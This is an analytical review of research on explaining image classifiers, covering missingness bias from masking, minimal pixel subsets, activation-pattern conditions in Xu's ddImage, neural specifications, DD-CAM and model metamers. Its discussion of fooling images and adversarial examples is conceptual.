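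In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how masking affects networks trained on ImageNet. They divided each photograph into 16-by-16-pixel patches and removed them in different orders. They painted the removed patches black for ResNet-50 but left them out entirely for ViT-S, a vision transformer. This is possible because vision transformers process an image as a set of separate patches.

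When half of the patches were missing at random, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It classified a partly masked flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black, whereas ViT-S classified it as a flatworm or a sea slug. Once a quarter of a photograph was black, most of ResNet-50's new predictions had little to do with the original one. Its label changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least important patches first.

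The network was evidently using the pattern of black squares itself as evidence. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias and report similar conclusions for other ways of filling the missing patches, other patch sizes and other convolutional networks. Training ResNet-50 with half of the patches missing reduced the bias considerably.

Carter and colleagues' scores show the same bias when individual pixels are removed and replaced with an average value. The original Inception v3 classified 0.75 per cent of photographs correctly from a random 10 per cent of their pixels, while a new copy trained on such reduced images reached 64.5 per cent. The pixels contained plenty of evidence about the class, but a network trained on whole photographs could not use it.

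On CIFAR-10, the original ResNet20 networks scored 9.98 per cent on 51 random pixels, with a standard deviation of 0.03 points over five runs. Random guessing on 10,000 pictures would have made the scores vary by about 0.3 points. A network that gives every picture the same label scores exactly 10 per cent, because the test set has equal numbers of each class. These networks therefore probably put almost every set of random pixels in one class. For pictures of other classes, backward selection would have to find pixels that overcome this default.

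Missingness bias alone can't produce the sufficient subsets, because masking usually changes a convolutional network's answer and these subsets preserve it. The bias does affect which pixels can preserve the answer, since the network's output depends on both the kept pixels and the pattern they make against the filling. On ImageNet, the classes that needed the fewest pixels included bath towel, wallet and fire screen, which each needed less than 2 per cent of the photograph on average. A towel is a plain textured surface and a fire screen is often a mesh, so dots on a plain background may already raise the network's scores for these classes slightly. This is a guess, because Carter and colleagues don't report how the network classifies the filling alone.

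Hase and colleagues train the network on masked inputs to make tests of this kind more meaningful. They add a second copy of every training example that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of its words. Across six text datasets, this lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by an average of 0.7 points and made the models much more robust to missing words.

In the retraining experiment, Carter and colleagues trained new networks only on reduced pictures, so their results concern what those pictures contain and can't show why the original network was confident. Researchers could instead train a network on both whole and masked pictures, then search for its sufficient subsets. If those subsets were just as small and unreadable, unfamiliarity with masks would no longer be a good explanation. Requiring the remaining pixels to suffice whatever the rest of the picture contains would also reduce the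 dependence on an arbitrary filling.

### Pixels that suit one network

There are about $6 \times 10^{86}$ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024. Backward selection tries only 524,800 masked versions of each picture, and it relies on a single network's probabilities at every step. If that network has quirks, such as an unusually strong response to a bright dot near one corner, the search will tend to keep the pixels that trigger them.

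Carter and colleagues tested this by giving the pixels selected for one network to other networks. A ResNet18 classified 94.8 per cent of test pictures correctly from the 51 pixels selected for it. Other networks trained on whole pictures scored much lower on the same pixels: 27.5 per cent for VGG16, 29.2 per cent for ResNet20, and 25.8 per cent for a second ResNet18.

The second ResNet18 had the same design and training data as the first but different random starting values. It still did no better than networks of other designs. This fits the argument of Hase and colleagues that chance factors in training strongly influence how a network responds to unfamiliar inputs. On whole pictures, however, all three designs scored above 92 per cent.

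Scores of 26 to 29 per cent are still well above the 10 per cent that such networks score on random pixels, so the selected pixels contain some evidence that different networks share. The low scores understate how much evidence the networks share, because none of them had learned to deal with masks, and a network may fail on a picture that contains useful evidence, as Inception v3 did on random pixels.

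A trained ResNet20 scores 29 per cent on ResNet18's pixels, but a ResNet20 trained on those pixels from the start scores 95 per cent, because it is trained on a whole set of reduced pictures and can learn what they have in common. Suppose ResNet18 treats an isolated bright dot at the lower left as evidence for a ship. The search will then keep such dots in many of the pictures that ResNet18 classifies as ships. Another trained network need not connect these dots with ships, but a new network can learn the connection from the reduced pictures.

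That connection doesn't have to exist in the original photographs. Bright dots at the lower left might be equally common in pictures of ships and frogs, and the search might keep them only when the network's answer is "ship". A new network couldn't learn from accidents that differed from one picture to the next, so successful retraining shows that the selection follows consistent rules, but not that those rules reflect regularities in the dataset.

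Carter and colleagues suggest another explanation for the poor transfer, which is that CIFAR-10 contains many separate patterns, each sufficient for accurate classification, and each network relies on its own selection of them. This is plausible too, because training on photographs determines which patterns a network uses, and even random pixels support 50 per cent accuracy. Testing the networks trained on random pixels with ResNet18's selection of pixels would help to separate the two explanations. If those pixels contain a pattern from the dataset, a network trained on other sparse pictures should be able to use it without training on that selection.

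People can sometimes recognise a reduced picture that only one network classifies correctly. In an experiment by Carrasco and colleagues, people could name most of one network's smallest crops, although other networks failed on nearly all of them. Poor transfer between networks may explain why a search settles on certain pixels, but whether people can recognise anything in them also depends on how the search breaks up the picture.

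### Adversarial examples and fooling images

The alterations that make a picture an adversarial example are often too small for people to notice. Networks can also be confident about artificial pictures in which people recognise nothing. *Deep neural networks are easily fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015) describes these pictures, which are often called fooling images. To a viewer, a sufficient subset of 51 pixels is more like a fooling image than an adversarial example, because the subject has disappeared and the network is still confident.

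Carter and colleagues distinguish their subsets from both because the remaining pixels are unaltered. This is true of each pixel, but less true of the whole picture. In CIFAR-10, according to Rong and colleagues, the values of adjacent pixels have a correlation of 0.89, so most pixels look much like their neighbours. Masking leaves single pixels on a flat background, where each forms a sharp dot that was not in the photograph. Convolutional networks compare neighbouring pixels, so they can respond to these new contrasts, much as ResNet-50 responded to the pattern of black squares.

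The methods for finding adversarial examples and sufficient subsets are also alike. A common way to make an adversarial example is to use the network's gradients to decide how to change the pixels, and the gradient search for sufficient subsets uses them to decide which pixels to mask. The subset search is far more restricted, because it can only keep a pixel or replace it with the filling. It is also meant to preserve the network's answer, whereas an attack is meant to change it.

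A useful experiment would be to search for pixels that suffice for a wrong class, as an attack would. For a picture that a network correctly classifies as a frog, the search could look for 51 pixels that the same network classifies as a ship with 99 per cent confidence. If it usually succeeded, the subsets would reveal little about the picture they came from, and masking would be another way to fool the network. If it usually failed, the pixels that suffice for "frog" would have to reflect something specific to that picture. Carter and colleagues searched only for the class that the network had predicted, so their results include sufficient subsets for wrong classes only where the network had already misclassified the whole picture.

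## Keeping the prediction compared with keeping the activation pattern

Carter and colleagues put a condition only on the network's output, which a network can reach in many ways. A stricter condition also requires its neurons to behave as they did on the whole image. In a master's thesis at McGill University, Xu compared the two kinds of condition on handwritten digits. Images that only had to keep their class shrank to a few dots, while images that had to keep the same neurons on and off stayed readable. Xu concludes that activation patterns capture information at a level similar to human perception. But the readable digits also seem to have kept far more of their pixels, which alone might explain why people can read them.

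### Reducing a digit with ddImage

Xu's program, ddImage, adapts the delta debugging algorithm ddmin to pictures. At each step it tries painting groups of visible pixels black and rejects any version that the network misclassifies or that breaks any other condition the experimenter has set. If several versions pass, it continues from the one with the highest probability for the correct class. The result is 1-minimal, as with ddmin.

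Unlike ddmin, ddImage never tests a group on its own, because Xu expected such large cuts to lower the probability too much. The preference for high probability applies under every condition, so even the search that preserves the activation pattern tends towards images the network classifies with high confidence.

The network was relatively small, with four layers, and was trained on MNIST. Xu reduced only test images that it classified correctly, and tried three ways of grouping the pixels. Grouping neighbouring pixels left clusters that formed thick dots or lines. Assigning pixels to groups in turn or at random left more scattered pixels, which made the digits somewhat easier to recognise. One would expect the opposite with photographs. The difference is presumably that people can recognise a digit from the overall path of its stroke, which scattered pixels can still trace. With a very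 low probability threshold, the digits were hard to read whichever grouping Xu used. The main experiments used groups of neighbouring pixels.

### Keeping the class, then a minimum probability

When the reduced image only had to keep its class, a few pixels remained. The thesis shows 40 examples, four for each digit. The network gave the whole digits probabilities between 0.20 and 0.83, and the reduced ones between 0.109 and 0.130, barely above the chance level of 0.1.

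Xu noticed that 1s tended to shrink to a dot in the middle of the image, and 4s to a dotted line there. But some 5s also shrank to a dot in the middle, so a person couldn't tell the digits apart from what was left.

At such low probabilities, the dots may not decide the class. The network must rank some digit first even for an entirely black image. An image classified as that digit would keep its class if every pixel were removed, and a single dot might be enough to move a close runner-up into first place. Xu doesn't report the network's output for a black image, which would show how much the dots add.

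Xu then required the correct class to keep a probability of at least 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. The digits became clearer as the threshold rose, but different digits could still leave similar shapes. A 0 tended to keep the lower half of its loop, while a 4 and a 6 both kept an upward curve.

However, 12 of the 40 examples at the highest threshold, 0.4, have probabilities below it, including all four 5s. The search accepts a reduction only if the result meets the threshold, so these 12 must be whole digits that it never reduced. Several of their probabilities also match those the thesis gives for whole digits elsewhere. Part of the improvement between 0.3 and 0.4 therefore comes from unreduced digits. The improvement between 0.2 and 0.3 is better evidence, because all the examples at those two thresholds meet them.

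### Keeping every neuron on or off

When the reduced image had to keep the whole digit's activation pattern as well as its label, the digit's shape survived. Thin strokes lost few pixels, and bold strokes lost more but mostly developed only small holes. In the 40 examples of this kind, the label's probability never fell more than 0.034 below its value for the whole digit, and in 24 it rose.

Since these images had higher probabilities than the earlier dots, Xu tested whether confidence explained the difference. For each digit, Xu first ran the search that kept the activation pattern, then used the probability of its result as the threshold for a new search that had to keep only the class. The two final images usually differed in probability by about 0.001 or less, but the one that kept the pattern looked more complete. The images from the new search often had broken strokes, and Xu judged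 some unrecognisable.

This comparison shows that two images with nearly the same probability can differ greatly in how readable they are. But most of the probabilities are low. Only 4 of the 30 pairs in the thesis are above 0.5, and half are below about 0.31. Xu points to the 3s as examples that became unrecognisable, but two of those three examples have thresholds of only 0.16 and 0.23, which let the search remove a great deal.

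In two other pairs, the image that kept the pattern has the same probability as the whole digit to four decimal places. The search may have removed only background that was already black. If so, those comparisons are between a reduced digit and an almost intact one.

### An example with four pixels

A made-up network with two neurons shows why preserving the pattern can require more pixels. Its input has four pixels, $x_1$ to $x_4$, each equal to 1 in the original image and 0 when masked. The neurons compute

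$$h_1=\max(0,\;2x_1+x_2-1)$$

$$h_2=\max(0,\;x_2+x_3+x_4-2)$$

The network combines them into a score, $z$, and chooses class A if the score is above zero and class B otherwise:

$$z=2h_1+0.1h_2-1,\qquad p(\text{A})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With all four pixels present, $h_1=2$ and $h_2=1$, so both neurons are on. The score is 3.1 and the probability of A is 0.957. The table shows the smallest input that meets each condition.

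| Condition | Pixels needed | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same class | $x_1$ | on | off | 0.73 |
| Probability of at least 0.9 | $x_1, x_2$ | on | off | 0.95 |
| Same activation pattern | $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4$ | on | on | 0.96 |

$x_1$ alone is enough to keep the class, because it gives $h_1=1$ and a score of 1. Without $x_1$, the score is below zero whatever the other pixels are. Adding $x_2$ raises $h_1$ to 2 and the score to 3, which takes the probability above 0.9.

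The second neuron is on only if $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are all present, and the first neuron then stays on only if $x_1$ is present too. So keeping the activation pattern requires all four pixels, even though $h_2$ adds only 0.1 to the score. Removing $x_3$ and $x_4$ would lower the probability by less than half a percentage point.

If the four pixels formed a stroke, the image that kept the pattern would show the complete stroke and look better to a person, though the network hardly uses one half of it. If $x_3$ and $x_4$ were specks of dirt, keeping the pattern would preserve the dirt, even if the weight of 0.1 were zero and $h_2$ had no influence on the answer.

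### Why a full pattern leaves little room for change

In the example, the first neuron is on when $2x_1+x_2>1$ and the second when $x_2+x_3+x_4>2$. Both inequalities are linear, so if we treat each possible image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, each inequality divides that space in two with a flat boundary.

The same holds for deeper networks of this kind. Once we know which neurons are on in the earlier layers, the input to each later neuron is again a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that the full pattern therefore gives one inequality for every hidden neuron. An image keeps the pattern only if it satisfies all the inequalities. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes the resulting region as a polyhedron, a flat-sided solid, here with as many dimensions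 as the image has pixels.

*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that the region is also convex, so if two images have the same pattern, every blend of them has it too. Within the region, the network computes each class score as a fixed weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so it applies the same calculation to a reduced image there as to the whole digit. A reduced image that only keeps its class may lie in any of the many regions where that class scores highest, and the network may classify it with a different calculation.

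These regions can be very small. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) measured the distance from 10,000 random points to the nearest boundary in networks trained on MNIST. The distance was between about 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of neurons, or 0.0004 to 0.0015 for a network with 1,000 neurons. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, masking one white pixel moves the image by 1, which is at least several hundred times as far. The pattern can still stay the same, because the image may move alongside the nearest boundaries instead of across them. But a search that has to avoid every boundary can't remove much of the stroke.

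This fits Xu's results, in which thin strokes remained almost whole. Each pixel in a bold stroke contributes a smaller share of a neuron's total input, which may be why the search could make holes in bold strokes.

In larger networks, a full pattern describes a single image more closely. According to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), several studies found that in sufficiently expressive networks each training image typically lies in its own region. Xu saw the same trend when looking for pairs of images with identical patterns. Xu found such pairs easily in a network with 30 neurons that classified only 32 per cent of MNIST digits correctly. Networks with about 80 per cent accuracy still had some, but those with 90 per cent had hardly any.

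### Patterns that belong to a class

The condition in ddImage used the full activation pattern of one image. A class-level pattern includes only the neurons that behave alike for most images of a class. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022), which Xu co-wrote, extracts such patterns by counting.

The pattern for each digit comes from running the training images through the network and recording how often each neuron is on. Given a relaxation factor $\delta$, such as 0.99, a neuron enters the pattern as "on" if it is on for at least a share $\delta$ of the images, and as "off" if it is on for at most a share $1-\delta$. All other neurons can take either state.

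Suppose there are 1,000 training images of a 0. One neuron is on for 995 of them, another for 8 and a third for 700. With $\delta=0.99$, the pattern requires the first neuron to be on and the second to be off, and leaves the third free. With $\delta=1$, it leaves all three free, because none of them is always on or always off. Lowering $\delta$ to 0.7 would also require the third neuron to be on. Despite its name, lowering the relaxation factor makes the pattern stricter, because it fixes the state of more neurons.

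Geng and colleagues applied this to a network with four layers of 256 neurons, then counted how many of the 10,000 MNIST test images followed each digit's pattern. The table adds up their counts for the ten digits.

| Relaxation factor | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
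| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

At 1.00, the patterns include almost every digit but are so loose that, for any two digits, Geng and colleagues could construct an input that followed both patterns. They proved that at 0.99 no input can follow the patterns of two different digits. For the digit 1, a verification program also proved that the network classifies every possible input that follows the 0.99 pattern as a 1. That pattern included 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1.

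They call it a candidate definition of the digit 1 that a machine can check. However, the proof is about the network's label, and it covers every set of 784 pixel values that satisfies the inequalities, including any that a person would not recognise as a 1.

Many of the neurons in these patterns may be unnecessary. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, freed neurons one at a time and kept each one free if the verification still succeeded. For the digit 0, the 0.99 pattern specified the states of 751 of the network's 1,024 neurons, but 480 were enough. The smaller pattern also included 98.8 per cent of the test images of a 0, compared with 71.5 per cent for the original. Preserving a full pattern, which specifies every neuron's state, may therefore require keeping many pixels that matter only to neurons the classification does not need.

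### The case for patterns as a guide to what people see

There is still a reasonable argument for Xu's interpretation. Keeping only the class the same can let the network reach its answer by a different calculation, as may have happened with the dots. If the aim is to find out what the network used in the original image, its internal activity should stay the same too. This also preserves readable strokes, as one would expect if the neurons respond to parts of strokes.

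The class-level patterns also support this. Two images of the same digit can differ greatly pixel by pixel and still follow the same pattern, so a network evidently learns some of what different versions of a digit have in common.

Xu also looked at misclassified test images that followed the pattern of the wrong digit. Many were ambiguous to people too. One image labelled 5 looked more like a 0, and another, labelled 9, had a large loop and only a short tail, so classifying it as a 0 seemed understandable. If an image follows the pattern for 0 because it has a 0's loop, the pattern reflects something people can see.

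But badly written digits are among the most likely to be misclassified whether or not they follow a wrong digit's pattern. A better test would ask people whether misclassified digits that follow such a pattern are more ambiguous than those that don't. Xu lists digits that follow no class's pattern among the cases for future study. Xu also selected and judged the examples in the thesis.

None of this evidence comes from the patterns in the ddImage experiment. Because the network was small, Xu used every neuron there instead of a pattern learned from many images of the digit. The condition preserved the network's response to one image, including its response to quirks of that person's handwriting. The result therefore can't show that what a network learns about a class matches what people recognise in it. A condition based on a class-level pattern would test this more directly. The support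 would be much stronger if the search could then remove a long tail or an unusual slant and still leave a readable digit.

Xu didn't have viewers classify the reduced digits either, but judged them by eye. This judgement is least reliable for the comparison at equal probability, because some of those images have broken strokes that another viewer might still be able to read.

Later work on neuron states doesn't assume that people can understand them directly. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) turns the states of hidden neurons into logical rules and uses a separate step to link them to features of the input so that people can interpret them. *VisionLogic* (2025) tested how well explanations based on visual concepts helped people understand a network's behaviour, for example in telling huskies from wolves, and reports a gain over two earlier methods. It didn't test whether an image remains recognisable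 when its activation pattern stays the same, but it shows that researchers can test such claims on people.

### A comparison at equal pixel count

The main weakness of the ddImage comparison is that Xu matched the probability but not the number of pixels. The smallest image that keeps both the activation pattern and the label can't be smaller than the smallest image that has to keep only the label, because it meets that condition too. In the four-pixel example, it is four times as large. The thesis gives no pixel counts, but it describes nearly whole strokes in one kind of image and broken strokes in the other, which suggests a large difference.

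The black filling makes this more important, because it leaves only pieces of the digit visible. Any condition that makes the search keep most of the stroke will leave something readable, even if the condition has nothing to do with neurons. A rule to keep nine-tenths of the white pixels might leave the digit just as readable.

To separate these explanations, an experimenter could reduce each digit while preserving its activation pattern, then count the stroke pixels that remain. If 80 remain, a second version would keep the 80 pixels that best preserve the probability, and a third would keep 80 stroke pixels chosen at random. For a fourth, a search could swap pixels in and out until it found 80 that gave the same label and about the same probability as the first version but a different activation pattern.

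Viewers would then choose a digit from 0 to 9 for each image, and each viewer would see only one version of any digit. The test would have to use bold digits that had lost many pixels in the search, because almost everyone could read a thin digit that was still nearly whole.

If people read the images with the original pattern more accurately than the other versions, the pattern would seem to select pixels that people find meaningful. If they read all the versions about equally well, the number of pixels would better explain how readable the images are. If they read the images that kept the pattern more accurately than the ones chosen for probability, but not more accurately than the random ones, that would suggest that choosing pixels for probability harms readability, perhaps because it concentrates them in one part of the stroke. Keeping the pattern would then merely avoid this harm.

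Repeating the test with several networks would also matter, because all the reduced digits come from one small network. Another network might have neurons that respond to isolated pixels instead of strokes, and preserving their states could leave images that look different.

### High confidence does not guarantee a readable image

Requiring a high probability does not always leave a recognisable image, despite the improvement between thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3. Carter and colleagues required 99 per cent confidence for the CIFAR-10 subsets described earlier, and people still could not tell what the remaining pixels showed.

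The thresholds in the two experiments aren't directly comparable. The whole digits in the thesis have probabilities of only 0.16 to 0.83, so a threshold of 0.4 is near the original value for many of them and forces the search to keep much of the stroke. The CIFAR-10 networks gave a probability of at least 0.99 to many whole pictures, but also to a few dozen well-chosen pixels. The result's readability seems to depend less on the threshold than on how much of the image the network needs to reach it. The subject also matters, because people can sometimes recognise a digit from a few bits of stroke on a black background, but rarely a frog from a few coloured dots.

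Preserving the full activation pattern would probably make those CIFAR-10 pictures readable too, but perhaps only because the search could remove almost nothing. The networks are much larger than Xu's, so an image would have to satisfy many more inequalities. Filling removed pixels with the average also changes almost all of them, whereas filling with black leaves a digit's background as it was. People would recognise the nearly complete photograph that remained, but they would learn little from it about which parts the network needed.

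A looser condition on fewer neurons could avoid this, but class-level patterns are harder to find for photographs. In a CIFAR-10 network with 2,568 neurons, Geng and colleagues found no pattern with $\delta=1$ and had to lower $\delta$ to 0.99 or below. Loosening the condition also gives the search more freedom to leave an input people can't recognise. Researchers have made inputs that look like noise to people but closely match a network's internal activity on a real image. *DD-CAM* (2026), which applies delta debugging to larger vision models, removes parts of the network's internal representation instead of pixels, and requires only the prediction, not the activation pattern, to stay the same.

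## Other methods that preserve a network's internal activity

Xu's reduced digits came from one small network, and white strokes on black may be an unusually easy case. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, tried a similar idea on ImageNet photographs. They looked for a small part of a photograph that gets the same label as the whole and produces similar activity inside the network. In their examples, the remaining part is mostly a patch of the animal, such as an otter's face and fur.

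### Learning a mask that keeps the activations

The classifier is a ResNet-18 whose learned values stay fixed. A second, smaller network takes a picture $x$ and outputs a mask $m$, with a 1 for each pixel to keep and a 0 for each pixel to remove. Multiplying the picture by the mask gives the reduced picture $e$. Removed pixels become zero, which is black if the multiplication comes before the usual preprocessing and an average colour if it comes after. Suhail and colleagues don't specify which order they use.

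They train the mask network to lower a weighted sum of seven penalties.

| Penalty | Formula | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Activation matching | $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, d(\phi_\ell(x),\phi_\ell(e))$ | Activations that differ from those on the whole picture |
| KL divergence | $D_{KL}(p(x)\parallel p(e))$ | Class probabilities that differ from the original ones |
| Cross-entropy | $-\log p_y(e)$ | A low probability for the original label |
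| Area | $\sum_{i,j} m_{i,j}$ | Keeping many pixels |
| Binarisation | $\sum_{i,j} (m_{i,j}-m_{i,j}^2)$ | Mask values between 0 and 1 |
| Total variation | $\sum_{i,j}(\lvert m_{i,j}-m_{i+1,j}\rvert+\lvert m_{i,j}-m_{i,j+1}\rvert)$ | Isolated pixels and ragged edges |
| Robustness | $-\log p_y(\tilde e)$ | A label that depends on what fills the removed area |

Here $\phi_\ell$ are the activations at layer $\ell$, $\alpha_\ell$ is the weight of that layer, and $d$ is a distance, in this case the mean squared error. The class probabilities are $p$, the original label is $y$, and $\tilde e$ is the reduced picture with random values in the removed area. The activation penalty covers five layers and compares how strongly neurons respond, whereas Xu's condition depended only on whether each neuron was on or off.

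For a photograph of an EntleBucher, a Swiss breed of dog, the mask kept about 5 per cent of the pixels. For one otter it kept about 2 per cent. At ResNet-18's usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, 2 per cent is about 1,000 pixels, about as many as in a whole CIFAR-10 picture. When a photograph contained several otters, the mask kept a separate patch on each.

The masks also plausibly explained two mistakes by ResNet-18. It had classified a wooden toilet seat as a paintbrush, and the mask kept little except the seat's decorative print. When it classified a stinkhorn mushroom as a goldfish, the mask kept some of the background along with the mushroom.

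It's unclear how much the activation penalty contributes to these results, because Suhail and colleagues don't show any masks made without it. The total variation penalty alone strongly favours connected patches. An isolated pixel adds 4 to this penalty, one for each side on which it meets a removed pixel, so 1,024 isolated pixels add 4,096. The same number in a 32 by 32 square add only 128. With this penalty, even a search that preserved only the label would probably leave patches instead of the scattered dots that Carter and colleagues found.

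The activations can't match very closely either. When 95 per cent of a photograph is blank, early neurons that respond to the blank areas all receive the same input, regardless of what those areas originally showed. The network's confidence was higher for the reduced picture of the EntleBucher than for the original, so the class probabilities had changed too. Suhail and colleagues weighted the area penalty heavily, so training could shrink the mask even when that made the match worse. Xu's search didn't allow this because its condition was exact.

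The penalty weights therefore determine how much of the image remains. In one set of examples, heavy area and total variation penalties left a very small patch, lighter ones left much of a dog with some background, and still lighter ones left the whole dog. The method doesn't check whether more could be removed, so these are not minimal inputs in the strict sense. Suhail and colleagues call the masks human-interpretable, but they show only a handful of pictures, report no averages and did not test the masks on viewers.

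### How many neurons a class needs

Another way to loosen Xu's condition is to keep it exact but apply it to fewer neurons. As described earlier, Geng and colleagues found that a verification program could prove the label 0 using 480 neurons, far fewer than in that digit's original pattern. The pattern for 1 similarly shrank from 745 neurons to 491, and the pattern for 4 from 712 to 506.

A network that classifies breast tumours needed an even smaller share of its neurons. It has 128, and the patterns for its two classes shrank from 102 neurons to 31 and from 93 to 32.

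Geng and colleagues accept a pattern if they can prove that the network correctly labels every input that follows it, or at least every such input close to a reference image.

Removing neurons from a pattern is simpler than removing pixels from a picture. Removing a neuron lets more inputs match the pattern, so a proof that failed before the removal will still fail after it. One pass through the neurons is therefore enough to find a pattern from which no neuron, or group of neurons, can be removed. One pass may not be enough for pixels, because some pixels count against the class, and removing one of them can make another pixel unnecessary.

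The reported sizes may still be too large, since a neuron stayed in the pattern whenever the program failed to reach an answer within five minutes. Starting with different neurons might also lead to a smaller pattern. The paper's appendix appears to contain copying errors, since the digits 2 and 7 have exactly the same pattern sizes as 0, 3 and 8 the same as 1, and 5 and 9 the same as 4. The results for breast tumours and for the three digits in the main text are safer to rely on.

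In this network, a full pattern would fix all 1,024 neurons, more than half of them unnecessarily. But freeing those neurons may not allow a search to remove half of the stroke. Geng and colleagues estimate that the region of images that follow the pattern for 0 became $10^8$ times larger when they reduced the pattern to 480 neurons. They measured this with a box around a typical image, multiplying together the ranges over which each of the 784 pixels could vary. The average widening per pixel is therefore

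$$(10^8)^{1/784}\approx 1.024$$

That average is only 2.4 per cent, while masking a white pixel changes it from white to black. Some pixels may have gained much more room to vary than others, so the average doesn't rule out large cuts. Running Xu's search with only the 480 neurons fixed would show how much of the stroke the search could remove.

For photographs, there are only estimates. Geng and colleagues used adversarial examples to estimate which of 8,192 neurons in the last layers of VGG-19 matter, and found between 661 and 1,863 for five ImageNet classes. No verification program can yet check a network of this size, so these patterns are not guaranteed.

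### Removing internal units instead of pixels

*DD-CAM* applies delta debugging to the network's internal units. In a convolutional network, the units are the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Each map is a small grid that records how strongly the network detects one learned feature in each part of the picture. In a vision transformer, the units are 196 lists of numbers near the end of the network, each representing one patch of the picture.

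The search sets groups of units to zero, runs the rest of the network, and keeps those units at zero if the top class stays the same. It preserves only the top class and removes as much of the internal activity as it can. This has one advantage over masking pixels, because zero is a natural value for an absent feature, whereas a photograph might contain black.

In networks such as ResNet-50, the final layer adds up what the feature maps contribute, so DD-CAM tests each map only once. Its developers claim that the result is still 1-minimal, but this isn't always true when some maps count against the class. Suppose a class leads its only rival by 0.5, and three maps contribute +2, +1 and −2.5 to that lead. Removing either positive map would make the lead negative, so the search keeps both. It then removes the negative map, which raises the lead to 3. The +1 map could now be removed too, but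 the search doesn't test it again.

To show the result as a picture, DD-CAM weights each surviving unit by how much the class score falls without it, combines the units into one grid and stretches the grid to the size of the photograph. In ResNet-50, the grid normally has 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels, so the highlighted area shows only roughly where the evidence is. The area can also be large, because even a single feature map covers the whole photograph.

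The developers tested the method on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and eight networks. Some of their measures test faithfulness, meaning whether the highlighted area affects the network's answer. Researchers usually measure this by dimming the photograph wherever the highlighting is weak, or by masking the highlighted area, and seeing how the network's confidence changes.

| Networks | Average loss of confidence with mainly the highlighted area left | Share of photographs with higher confidence | Average loss of confidence with the highlighted area masked |
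|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0, Inception-v3 | 14% | 47% | 39% |
| VGG-11, VGG-16, VGG-19 | 16% | 31% | 54% |
| Two vision transformers | 8% | 60% | 40% |

DD-CAM did better than seven similar methods in 15 of 18 comparisons, though often by little. In the first group of networks, it lost 14 per cent of the confidence and the next best method lost 15. These scores measure only the network's response. The sparse CIFAR-10 subsets would also do well on a test of retained confidence, though people could hardly read them.

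A second experiment compared the highlighted areas with boxes that radiologists had drawn around signs of disease on 1,000 chest X-rays. DD-CAM's average overlap with the boxes, measured as the shared area divided by the total area covered by either, was 0.263, compared with 0.181 for the best of the other methods. On average, DD-CAM's highlighting covered 69 per cent of the box, but only 31 per cent of the highlighted area lay inside it. The highlighted area must typically have been about twice as large as the box.

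Even a perfect overlap wouldn't show that people recognise the region. The radiologists drew their boxes while looking at the whole X-ray, and nobody asked them to diagnose from the highlighted part alone. A region that exactly filled the box could still leave out the surrounding tissue that a radiologist needs for comparison. In the study by Jethani and colleagues, by contrast, two radiologists judged whether the selected regions showed enough for a diagnosis.

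### Matching activity in pictures that look like noise

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) provide the best human evidence on preserved activity in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They made artificial pictures that a network processes almost exactly like a given photograph, rather than deleting parts of the photograph. They call these pictures model metamers, after the vision science term for physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart.

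To make one, they run a photograph through the network and record the activations $A$ at a chosen stage. They then start from random noise and adjust all of its pixels so that its own activations $A'$ at that stage come closer to $A$. Each picture takes 24,000 small steps, which lower the relative error

$$\frac{\lVert A-A'\rVert}{\lVert A\rVert}$$

Feather and colleagues used a metamer only if it passed two checks. On three measures, its activations had to match the photograph's more closely than training pictures' activations matched each other in a million random pairs. The network also had to give the metamer and the photograph the same label. Each stage of these networks uses only the output of earlier stages, so a match at one stage carries over to all later ones, but earlier stages can still respond quite differently to the two images.

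The photographs came from ImageNet, 25 for each of 16 categories such as bear, clock and truck. Online participants saw a picture for 0.3 seconds, then a burst of visual noise, and then chose one of the 16 categories. Nobody saw more than one version of the same photograph. Guessing would give 6.25 per cent correct. In an earlier laboratory test of the same task, people classified 89 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly. The online participants did at least as well, so the short viewing time did not seriously hinder them.

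The first experiment covered five standard networks and had 22 participants. Recognition depended on the stage that the metamers matched:

- At early stages, people could recognise the metamers of most networks, and these looked much like the original photographs.
- At later stages, recognition fell.
- At the last stages, it was close to the 6.25 per cent expected from guessing, and many of the pictures looked like noise.

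The networks classified the metamers about as well as they classified the photographs. A second experiment, with 21 participants and five networks trained on larger datasets, gave the same result. People's wrong answers on late-stage metamers followed no detectable pattern, so they apparently didn't recognise even a related category.

The correlations between the activations were generally close to 1, and metamers that matched better were no easier to recognise, so poor matching doesn't explain the failure to recognise them.

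When Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to all the others, the other networks also generally mislabelled the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 stages of the various networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely those that people recognised. Many of the input changes that don't affect a late stage therefore seem to be specific to one network. Likewise, the sparse pixels that Carter and colleagues selected for one ResNet18 were rarely enough for another.

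Feather and colleagues also tried a smoothness penalty, which discourages large differences between neighbouring pixels. It made the metamers of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, easier to recognise without any change to the network, though they were still much harder to recognise than ordinary photographs. The total variation penalty in Activation Matching may likewise make the result look more meaningful than the activations require. Feather and colleagues left such penalties out of their main experiments because they wanted to test the network alone.

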